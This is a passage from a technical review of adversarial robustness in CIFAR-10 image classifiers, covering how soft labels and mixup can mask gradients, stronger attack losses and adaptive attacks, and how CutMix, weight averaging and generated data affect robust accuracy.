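$$\nabla_x L=(1-p_y)\Big[\sum_{i\neq y}w_i\,\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{1-p_y}$$

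PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the factor 1 − p_y has no effect unless it is so small that the gradient rounds to zero in floating point. This happens in overconfident networks, and soft labels prevent it. The problems with soft labels come from the weights w_i, where w_i is wrong class i's share of the total probability the network gives to wrong classes.

Suppose that raising one colour value in a picture of a cat by one step raises the logit for "dog" by 0.9, lowers each of the other eight wrong logits by 0.2, and leaves the logit for "cat" unchanged. If "dog" has 80% of the probability on the wrong classes and the others have 2.5% each, the bracket is 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. PGD then raises the value, which pushes the prediction towards "dog". If all nine wrong classes are equally likely, the bracket is (0.9 − 1.6)/9, or about −0.08, and PGD lowers the value. This raises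 the average of the nine wrong logits but lowers the logit for "dog", the easiest wrong class to reach.

In an ordinary network, this problem usually goes away once "dog" pulls ahead of the other wrong classes, because it then takes nearly all the weight. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* that the logits of a CIFAR-10 network ranged from about −5 to 15 when it was trained with hard labels, but only from −0.3 to 2.2 with label smoothing at s = 0.55. Suppose an attack has raised the "dog" logit halfway from the other wrong logits to the "cat" logit. In the first network, "dog" is 10 above the other wrong classes and has more than 99.9% of the weight. In the second, it is 1.25 above them and has only 30%, with the rest spread over the other eight classes.

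### Margin and DLR losses

The CW margin loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, uses only the strongest wrong class i. Its gradient is ∇z_i − ∇z_y, regardless of the other classes' probabilities. But when the wrong classes are nearly tied, the strongest one can change from step to step. A targeted attack avoids this by fixing one wrong class t for the whole run. The attacker repeats the run with other target classes and needs only one run to succeed.

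The basic DLR loss divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack's targeted version puts the chosen class t in place of the strongest wrong class and changes the denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The change is necessary because, if t were the third-ranked class, the basic denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then be stuck at −1 and have no gradient.

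Rescaling the logits doesn't change either form, because the scale cancels in the fraction, but it can change the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. If two wrong classes have logits of 1 and 0, their weights are 73% and 27%. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the weights 99.995% and 0.005%, so PGD may take a different direction on a network that makes the same decisions. With the plain margin loss, rescaling changes only the size of the gradient, which doesn't affect PGD except at numerical extremes.

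DLR has a further advantage on networks with nearly tied wrong classes. For a correctly classified image, let a be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up and b the runner-up's lead over the third class. Differentiating the basic form gives a gradient proportional to

$$(a+b)\,\nabla z_{\pi_2}-b\,\nabla z_y-a\,\nabla z_{\pi_3}$$

With logits of 2.5 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", the weights are 2.5 on "dog", −0.1 on "cat" and −2.4 on "frog". The attack mostly raises "dog" and lowers "frog", and barely lowers "cat". Cross-entropy would instead raise both "dog" and "frog".

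### The four defences, attack by attack

Croce and Hein published the accuracy that remained after each attack. They separately ran the untargeted DLR attack, which was not part of AutoAttack, for comparison.

| Attack | Mądry network | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 64.42% | 71.40% | 56.64% | 59.09% |
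| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 46.03% | 48.96% | 49.40% | 48.41% | 40.33% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 37.29% | 37.54% | 35.93% | 33.61% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 38.48% | 38.99% | 35.41% | 31.19% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 59.12% | 66.88% | 61.30% | 64.22% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.64% | 36.45% | 34.22% | 29.35% |

The gradient explanation fits the adversarial interpolation model well. Its accuracy drops by 22 points when DLR replaces cross-entropy as the attack loss, and by another 12 when the attack targets one class at a time. The Mądry network was trained with hard labels, and its accuracy changes by less than two points with the choice of loss. The untargeted DLR attack used five restarts and the cross-entropy attack used none, but the restarts explain little of the 22-point drop, because cross-entropy with five restarts still left the interpolation model at 69.36%.

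Averaging over wrong classes is only part of the problem. In the same experiments, the interpolation model still had about 64% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the untargeted margin loss, which does not average. Step size also mattered. The next table gives the same model's accuracy under 100 steps of ordinary PGD with five restarts.

| Loss | Step 0.8/255 | Step 2/255 | Step 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
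| Cross-entropy | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |
| Margin | 67.00% | 66.61% | 57.87% |
| DLR | 59.16% | 56.77% | 46.72% |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and switching from the smallest step to the largest lowered it by 9 to 12. The largest step, 16/255, is twice the budget, so it can move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. The largest step weakened the attack on the Mądry network with all three losses but strengthened it on the interpolation model, which suggests that the interpolation model's gradients near the original image were misleading.

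### Direct tests of the explanation

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested the same four defences by splitting the margin loss into two terms, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If the term that lowers the correct logit has much larger gradients, it decides the direction of the attack, even when only raising the wrong logit leads to a misclassification. In the paper's one-dimensional example, an attack on the full margin moves right, where the correct logit falls steeply but never drops below the wrong one, so the attack fails. Moving left would raise the wrong logit far enough to succeed.

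They ran 20-step PGD with the same step size on four losses: cross-entropy, the full margin, and each of the margin's two terms alone (raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one). On a network with ordinary PGD training, either term alone made a weaker attack than the full margin, as expected with half the information. On all four defences, raising the wrong logit alone worked better than the full margin. Cross-entropy did about as well as lowering the correct logit alone. The averaging explanation predicts this, because the gradients of nine equally weighted wrong classes largely cancel and leave little besides the term for the correct class.

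For one test image on the interpolation model, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit but rose sharply in the opposite direction. An attack using the targeted DLR loss can move in that opposite direction. If the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, the loss's derivative with respect to the correct logit is positive, so the attack starts by raising the correct logit.

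Based on these findings, Ma and colleagues designed an attack called margin decomposition. It attacks one term of the margin for the first 20 of 100 steps, then the full margin. The term changes between restarts. They used the attack to isolate the effect of label smoothing on WRN-34-10, with labels that put about half their probability on the true class.

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
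|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 5.8 points under PGD but did not raise it under margin decomposition, a stronger attack. This is the most direct evidence that soft labels inflate PGD results, because nothing else in training changed. It doesn't show how they do so, because margin decomposition also starts with much larger steps than the PGD attack it was compared with.

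Step size probably explains much of the overrating. When Ma and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, using a plain margin loss and a fixed step of 0.8/255, the interpolation model kept 66.30% accuracy. Targeted DLR, with Auto-PGD's larger steps, left it with 37.53%. The same two attacks left the feature scattering model with 43.37% and 37.29%, so the choice of target accounted for most of that model's drop in accuracy.

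Sensible adversarial learning has the same weakness without soft labels. Ma and colleagues suspect that stopping the training attack at a fixed probability also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes, but they did not test this separately.

Results from networks trained with smoothed labels and no adversarial training are even stronger evidence that the step size and starting point matter. Fu and colleagues trained one with s = 0.19, which had 94.74% clean accuracy and 74.83% under PGD-20. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in the attack lowered accuracy only to 74.10%. Auto-PGD, which still used cross-entropy, cut it to 6.86%. An attack with 20 restarts, each beginning with a push towards a random combination of logits, cut it to 0.15%. A better loss was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to break this network. The averaging effect seems to matter more in the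 adversarially trained interpolation model, which withstood Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

### Why the usual checks missed the problem

Researchers who suspect gradient masking often run PGD for more steps, try adversarial examples from another network, or increase the perturbation budget until the model misclassifies every image. Lamb and colleagues did all three for interpolated adversarial training, and Lee and colleagues used transfer attacks to defend AVmixup against this suspicion. Ma and colleagues ran a fuller set of checks on the four defences. They reported attack success rates, which the table converts to accuracy. Their bilateral model, which has 90.73% clean accuracy, differs from Croce and Hein's.

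| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.40% | 76.94% | 72.71% | 71.10% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 68.64% | 72.48% | 59.86% | 60.95% |
| PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts | 64.10% | 70.70% | 56.00% | 64.08% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 88.89% | 89.11% | 90.10% | 90.77% |
| SPSA (query-based) | 71.80% | 75.20% | 62.10% | 64.00% |
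| PGD, unlimited budget | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Margin decomposition | 42.16% | 45.07% | 39.91% | 39.39% |

The runs with 100 restarts and with SPSA used 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two from the other rows mean little. All four models passed the checks. PGD was stronger than FGSM, attacks using the model's own gradients were stronger than transferred examples, and attacks with an unlimited budget always succeeded. Trying 100,000 random perturbations on each of 1,000 images that had survived PGD found no adversarial examples.

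A PGD attack with more steps still follows the same misleading gradient. Even if the loss levels off, it may be much higher elsewhere in the permitted range. Restarts help only if enough starting points have useful gradients nearby. On the interpolation model, going from 40 steps to 100 runs of 400 steps lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, while margin decomposition lowered it by 27 points. More steps can even weaken an attack if the evaluator shrinks each step to match. In Fu and colleagues' test of label smoothing without adversarial training, accuracy rose from 64.01% under PGD-10 to 74.83% under PGD-20, which took steps half as large.

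Transfer attacks detect gradient masking only when the model's own gradients produce weaker attacks than another network's. The transferred examples here left accuracy within 1.5 points of the clean figure, so an attack using the model's own gradients could be stronger even if those gradients were misleading. An ordinary network's adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that adversarial training removes, so they tend to fail on a robust network whether or not its gradients are misleading. A more similar source network gives a harder test, but if it was trained with the same soft labels, its gradients could mislead PGD in the same way.

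An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the image altogether. Success shows that the gradients are useful in at least some places, but not how well PGD searches within 8/255. Lamb and colleagues' ResNet-18 also passed this check, but they did not try it on the wide network, the architecture whose accuracy fell sharply under AutoAttack in Chen and colleagues' rerun.

Query-based attacks do not use the model's gradients, but they can still overrate its robustness. Square Attack left the interpolation model at 66.88% accuracy, close to the 68.7% that its developers had reported and 29 points above the result with targeted DLR. Random search is less efficient than a good gradient attack, and on the Mądry network it also left accuracy 9 points higher than AutoAttack did. When a query-based attack beats the gradient attacks, it is a sign of possible gradient masking. Square Attack beat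 cross-entropy Auto-PGD by 4.5 points on adversarial interpolation and 5.3 on feature scattering, but it did worse than cross-entropy Auto-PGD on the other two defences, so there was no such sign there.

A query-based attack also needs a loss to compare one attempt with the next. SPSA estimates the gradient of that loss from many small random changes to the input, so a poor loss weakens SPSA much as it weakens PGD. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the two-stage losses from margin decomposition and the same number of queries, the interpolation model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.7%.

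### Mixup inference

The test-time blending in *Mixup Inference* makes the evaluation harder still. The defence averages the network's predictions F over blends of the incoming image x with N clean images x₁, …, x_N:

$$F_{\mathrm{MI}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}F\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_k\big)$$

The experiments used 30 blends per image. In the main version, the other images come from any class except the one the network first predicted, so if an attack has made a cat look like a dog, no dogs go into the blends. With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8 shrinks to 4.8. If the remaining perturbation had no effect, a network with perfectly linear predictions would give "cat" a probability of at least 0.6 for each blend.

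Shrinking the perturbation may help less than it seems to, because blending also reduces the cat's own contribution to the prediction to 0.6. If the network responds linearly to the perturbation too, the perturbation's effect shrinks by the same factor, and the attacker is no worse off.

The published gains were nevertheless large. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 with interpolated adversarial training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

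| Processing at test time | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Mixup inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

In these tests the attacker computed the perturbation against the network alone, without knowing about the processing. Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy by 11 points, so disrupting a finely tuned perturbation may account for much of the gain. An attacker who knows about the processing can allow for it.

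*Mixup Inference* included an adaptive attack, which made a separate perturbation for each of several blends and averaged them. The averaged perturbation may not work on any of the blends. If one perturbation raises a colour value by 8 and another lowers it by 8, they cancel. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues averaged the gradients instead. At every PGD step, they drew many random blends, computed the gradient for each, and moved the image in the direction of the mean. If two blends give gradients of +3 and −1 for that colour value, the mean is +1, and the attack takes a full step upwards. This tunes the perturbation to the averaged prediction that the defence uses.

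This attack lowered the accuracy of the strongest version, which included adversarial training, from 57% to 43.9%. The baseline without mixup inference scored 42.5%. Mixup inference therefore added at most about 1.4 points to the robust accuracy from adversarial training alone, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points in the original experiment.

### What a sound test must include

Designing such an attack by hand takes expertise. Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate part of this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool searches over combinations of attacks, step sizes, losses and simplified versions of the network. It tests candidates on a small sample of images, keeps the best, and builds a sequence of up to three attacks. On 10 of 24 models, the share of images for which it found adversarial examples was 3 to 51 percentage points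 higher than with AutoAttack.

Yao and colleagues tested only one of the four defences, feature scattering, and did not test mixup inference. Their search lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 37.11%, which did not improve on AutoAttack's 36.74%. Ma and colleagues lowered it to 36.25%, slightly below both, with an ensemble that included margin decomposition. These three quite different procedures agree to within one percentage point, so it is less likely that AutoAttack's figure for feature scattering is still far too high. Yao and colleagues also found that their search chose cross-entropy less often than DLR or a margin-type loss, and they question using cross-entropy as the default for measuring robustness.

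For a network trained with soft labels or interpolation, AutoAttack is the minimum. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool is enough, and on two of the four defences that both they and Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defence completely. A test designed for these networks should also cover the following:

- **The loss.** A higher loss should mean that the attack is closer to success. Cross-entropy fails this test. An image with probabilities of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.067 for each other class has a loss of 0.92 and is classified correctly, while one with 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog" has a loss of 0.80 and is not. The attack should therefore use logit differences and aim at each wrong class in turn.
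- **The search.** The evaluator should try several step sizes, including first steps larger than the budget, and starting points with different logits. Repeating the same small steps from random points was not enough for any of the four defences.
- **The whole procedure.** If the defence blends or otherwise changes images at test time, the attack must go through the same process and average its gradients over the random choices.
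- **The baseline.** A network with ordinary adversarial training should face the same attack with the same effort. An accuracy of 43.9% looks like a success for mixup inference until one sees the 42.5% without it.

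## Mixup and CutMix with weight averaging

Mixup can also serve as ordinary data augmentation in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues applied it before the attack to counter robust overfitting, and also tried cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image. They tuned both methods on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. Mixup draws its mixing weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution. They varied α from 0.2 to 2.0, and 1.4 worked best.

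| Training | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | Clean, last | PGD-10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 81.8% | 53.3% | – | – |
| Cutout | 83.6% | 53.3% | 83.2% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 81.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 50.9% |

At the best checkpoint, mixup's robust accuracy was 0.4 points higher than early stopping's, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. By the end of training it was behind on both measures, and its clean accuracy swung by about three points from epoch to epoch. Judging by robustness, Rice and colleagues concluded that neither method improved on early stopping, although cutout raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points without lowering robustness. Of the remedies, only more data clearly raised robust accuracy. With 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, the network reached 59.8% under PGD-10.

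### Pasting patches instead of blending pixels

CutMix, like mixup, combines two training images and their labels, but it pastes a patch of one image onto the other instead of blending them:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The mask M is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of pixels that still come from x_i. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. If the patch comes from a picture of a dog and the rest shows a cat, the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. In the earlier example, mixup blended colour values of 200 and 100 to 170, whereas CutMix keeps either 200 or 100, depending on whether the pixel lies inside the patch.

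CutMix therefore leaves edges and textures intact except at the border of the patch, while mixup fades them across the whole image and overlays those of a second image. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues suspect in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that adversarial training depends on such low-level detail. They found that CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, and mixup with blends close to one of the originals. Operations that distort colours without moving anything, such as inverting them, also harmed robustness. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because inverted colours are also unlike anything in the test set.

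### Why weight averaging helps

Rebuffi and colleagues reversed the earlier conclusion about augmentation by evaluating a running average of the weights. They expected the average to help most when robust accuracy stays level late in training. For example, three successive versions of a network might be given the same attacked picture of a cat, and the logit for "cat" might lead the logit for "dog" by 1.0, 0.5 and −0.6. The third version is wrong, but the average lead is 0.3, so the average is right. If robust overfitting has set in and the leads are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the average lead is −0.5, so the average is wrong too.

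Averaging can therefore correct errors that come and go, but not a steady decline. Without weight averaging, the usual augmentation (padding the image and cropping it at random) leads to robust overfitting as soon as the learning rate drops. Mixup and CutMix keep robust accuracy stable.

Snapshots of a network can have similar robust accuracy but fail on different images. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run, taken 2,000 steps apart, with robust accuracies of 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. On average, each snapshot failed on 888 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that the other two classified correctly. A majority vote would correct all of those errors, but it would still fail wherever at least two snapshots were wrong. The gain from averaging the weights is harder to predict, because each snapshot faced its own attack, while an attack on the averaged network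 needs one perturbation that fools that network.

Averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions only if the predictions change linearly with the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues assume they do, arguing that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. This argument is a heuristic, because a network can be nearly linear in the image without being nearly linear in its weights. They also tested prediction averaging directly, using pairs of separately trained networks. Two CutMix networks reached 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.8 points more than one alone. Two networks trained with cropping reached 55.69%, 1.3 points more than the 54.44% given for a single network. Elsewhere, the paper reports 54.44% as the score of a weight-averaged network. Against the unaveraged 53.66%, the gain would be 2.0 points, still less than the gain with CutMix.

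The length of the average also matters. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs in these experiments. CutMix kept improving up to that value, the largest tested. Cropping did best at τ = 0.9925, which covers about 130 steps, because a longer average included too many overfitted versions of the model. The main comparison used 0.999 for every augmentation, so a shorter average would probably have narrowed CutMix's lead somewhat.

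### CutMix raised clean and robust accuracy on wide networks

Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs and chose checkpoints using held-out images. Their attack, AA+MT, runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, then a targeted attack on the logit margin with ten restarts.

| Augmentation | Robust, no averaging | Robust, averaging | Clean, averaging |
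|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | – |
| Pad and crop (baseline) | 53.66% | 54.44% | 84.32% |
| Mixup | – | about 55.5% | – |
| AutoAugment | – | 55.68% | 86.51% |
| RandAugment | – | 55.46% | 86.65% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | 86.22% |

AutoAugment and RandAugment apply sequences of operations such as rotation and contrast changes. The paper shows mixup's clean accuracy only as a point on a graph and reports no clean accuracy for training without augmentation.

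With weight averaging, CutMix gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points of robust accuracy over the cropping baseline. (Another table in the same paper gives CutMix's clean accuracy as 86.09%, which makes the first gain 1.8 points.) Without averaging, CutMix was about a point less robust than the baseline. Averaging added about five points to CutMix's robust accuracy and less than one to the baseline's. The CutMix network's robust accuracy is 57.61% under full AutoAttack, almost the same as under AA+MT. Square Attack also finds no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

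Three other patch methods also did better than the baseline: cutout, RICAP (which assembles a picture from pieces of four others) and SmoothMix (a relative of CutMix). The three methods and CutMix raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

Mixup raised robust accuracy by only about one point, and only with both weight averaging and mild blending. Its best setting was α = 0.2, at which one image has at least 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of draws. At α = 1.4, which Rice and colleagues preferred, this happens in only about one draw in eight, and the averaged network reached 53.75%, less than the baseline. Averaging alone would therefore probably not have made mixup help in their experiment, although they used a smaller network.

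Cropping improves robustness more than CutMix does. Compared with no augmentation, cropping raised robust accuracy by 4.7 points with weight averaging and by 11.4 points without it.

The effect on clean accuracy depended on the size of the network. All the networks in the next table use weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, crop | Clean, CutMix | AA+MT, crop | AA+MT, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
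| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

CutMix raised robust accuracy on all six networks. Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points on the wide networks but fell by 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and 1.3 on ResNet-34. A small network already fits adversarial examples poorly, and CutMix makes the images harder to fit. CutMix is therefore a bad choice for recovering clean accuracy on a ResNet-18. The many ResNet-18 results for other methods are also a poor guide to how augmentation affects larger networks.

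On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy gains were larger. Clean accuracy rose from 59.05% to 62.97% for WRN-28-10 and from 59.65% to 65.76% for WRN-70-16, while robust accuracy rose by 1.8 and 2.6 points respectively. For these two CutMix networks, robust accuracy was 0.7 to 0.8 points lower under full AutoAttack than under AA+MT. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.5. A patch from another SVHN photograph can add a second house number, which makes the mixed label less reliable. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.0.

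### A study that found the opposite

In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) judged mixup and CutMix much less favourably. They suspected that the gains credited to new augmentations in earlier work came from old ones, since researchers nearly always add mixup or CutMix to flips and crops. They also objected that most studies augment a fixed share of the images.

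They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with mixup, manifold mixup, CutMix or cutout. On CIFAR-10, they also trained with images from a generative model. They tested each method alone and combined with classical augmentation (rotation, colour changes and horizontal flips). They varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100% in ten steps, with three runs per setting. They then attacked each network using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 or an L2 budget of 0.1.

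Mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix, each used alone, made networks considerably less robust than no augmentation, and robustness fell further as the share of augmented images grew. Cutout reduced robustness slightly, and generated images made little difference. Classical augmentation alone gave a large improvement. Adding mixup or CutMix made that improvement smaller, though every combination with classical augmentation still produced a more robust network than no augmentation.

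Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also found that random noise changed the predictions of the less robust networks more often, which suggests that these networks have more irregular decision boundaries. In addition, they found that Mixup and CutMix images were closer than the others to a set of artificial images whose features predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Both findings are correlations across a handful of methods.

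None of these networks were adversarially trained, so the study does not test Rebuffi and colleagues' claim. Classical augmentation also cannot explain CutMix's gain in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, because the baseline used padding and cropping too. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues list that earlier work as showing that CutMix does not affect robustness and mixup harms it. This matches the earlier work's results without weight averaging but leaves out its results with weight averaging.

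One result in the study is more directly relevant to the theory that mixup protects a network against small attacks. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, far smaller than in the earlier tests, mixup alone still reduced robustness to PGD, so the theoretical guarantee seems to have little practical value even for very small perturbations.

### What the leading recipes use

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed each model's network and any extra training images, but not its augmentation or labels. The papers behind three of the top eleven entries give those details for their own models. The leaderboard doesn't show which augmentation or labels the four highest entries used.

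The models in fifth and tenth place come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Both use weight averaging and label smoothing with s of about 0.9, but neither mixup nor CutMix. The eleventh-placed model, from 2021, uses CutMix and real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. It has 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy.

CutMix still compares well when no extra images are available. According to the leaderboard's notes, the best listed model trained without extra or generated images had 58.09% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with CutMix that reached 60.07%, though it is not listed and is also a larger network.

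The leaderboard's 98 robust models date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so it doesn't cover the most recent recipes. Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy these models give up. The ten most robust average 93.65%, against 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap is due to differences in architecture. An ordinary wide network similar to the fifth-placed model has 95.34% clean accuracy, only 2.1 points more than the robust one. Even this comparison understates the loss, because the robust model had the advantage of training on 50 million generated images.

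In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the wide residual network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. Their largest model has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, 2.1 and 1.3 points more than the top entry on the leaderboard. They kept the weight averaging, generated images and label smoothing of Wang and colleagues, with stronger smoothing (s of about 0.6), and list neither mixup nor CutMix among the ingredients. Some newer methods still use interpolation, such as robust alignment, the 2026 method that blends two attacked versions of one photograph, but its published results are for much smaller networks and are far below these.

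### Separating the ingredients

Both papers also report experiments that change one ingredient at a time, since the final accuracy of such a recipe does not show how much each one contributes. The generated images come from a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into pictures) trained only on CIFAR-10's training images.

| Change | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | +6.6 | +9.0 |
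| Train for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | WRN-28-10 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| Use WRN-70-16 instead | WRN-28-10 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Smooth the labels, s about 0.9 | WRN-28-10 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Use CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Train for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 | ViT-L/2 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| Use the larger ViT-L/2 instead | ViT-B/2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Smooth the labels, s about 0.9 | ViT-B/2 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

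In every row except the first, the networks on both sides of the comparison were trained with generated images. Effects of this kind don't simply add up. For example, a long training run helps only when there is enough data.

Generated images have a far larger effect than anything else in the table. Without them, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had 84.55% clean accuracy and 54.37% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as Rebuffi and colleagues' cropping baseline. From there, generated images raised clean accuracy more than three times as much as CutMix had, and robust accuracy almost three times as much. The transformer benefits from them even more. In a 1,000-epoch run, using generated images for 80% of the training data raised its clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.17% and its accuracy under PGD-40 from 56.85% to 73.52%.

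Label smoothing gives a small but consistent gain, about as large as without generated data. The gains with the WRN-28-10 recipe are well outside the noise, since five runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points in clean accuracy and 0.12 under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues report no spread for the transformer, so part of its gain could be chance. Varying s between 0.6 and 0.9 changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points. Lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3 raised the transformer's clean accuracy by 1.0 point, more than any smoothing setting did, but its robust accuracy by only 0.3.

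Neither paper tested its recipe without weight averaging, so its share of these results is unknown.

The drop in accuracy from CutMix makes sense if its main benefit is preventing robust overfitting, because generated images already do that. Between its best and last checkpoints, the WRN-28-10 lost 9.1 points under AutoAttack without generated images and none with 500,000 of them. With generated images, CutMix therefore has little overfitting left to prevent, but it still makes the training images harder to fit.

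A larger network may have enough capacity to benefit from CutMix even when it trains on extra data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of the same work, reports that a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% robust accuracy with CutMix alone, 63.58% with generated images alone and 64.20% with both. CutMix therefore added 0.6 points to the result with generated images. The effect of CutMix also depended on network size when the extra data were 500,000 real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. It lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56% and its clean accuracy from 90.51% to 92.23%.

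Wang and colleagues tested CutMix only on the smaller network, then left it out of both. Adding it to their WRN-70-16 or to the transformer might still gain a fraction of a point.
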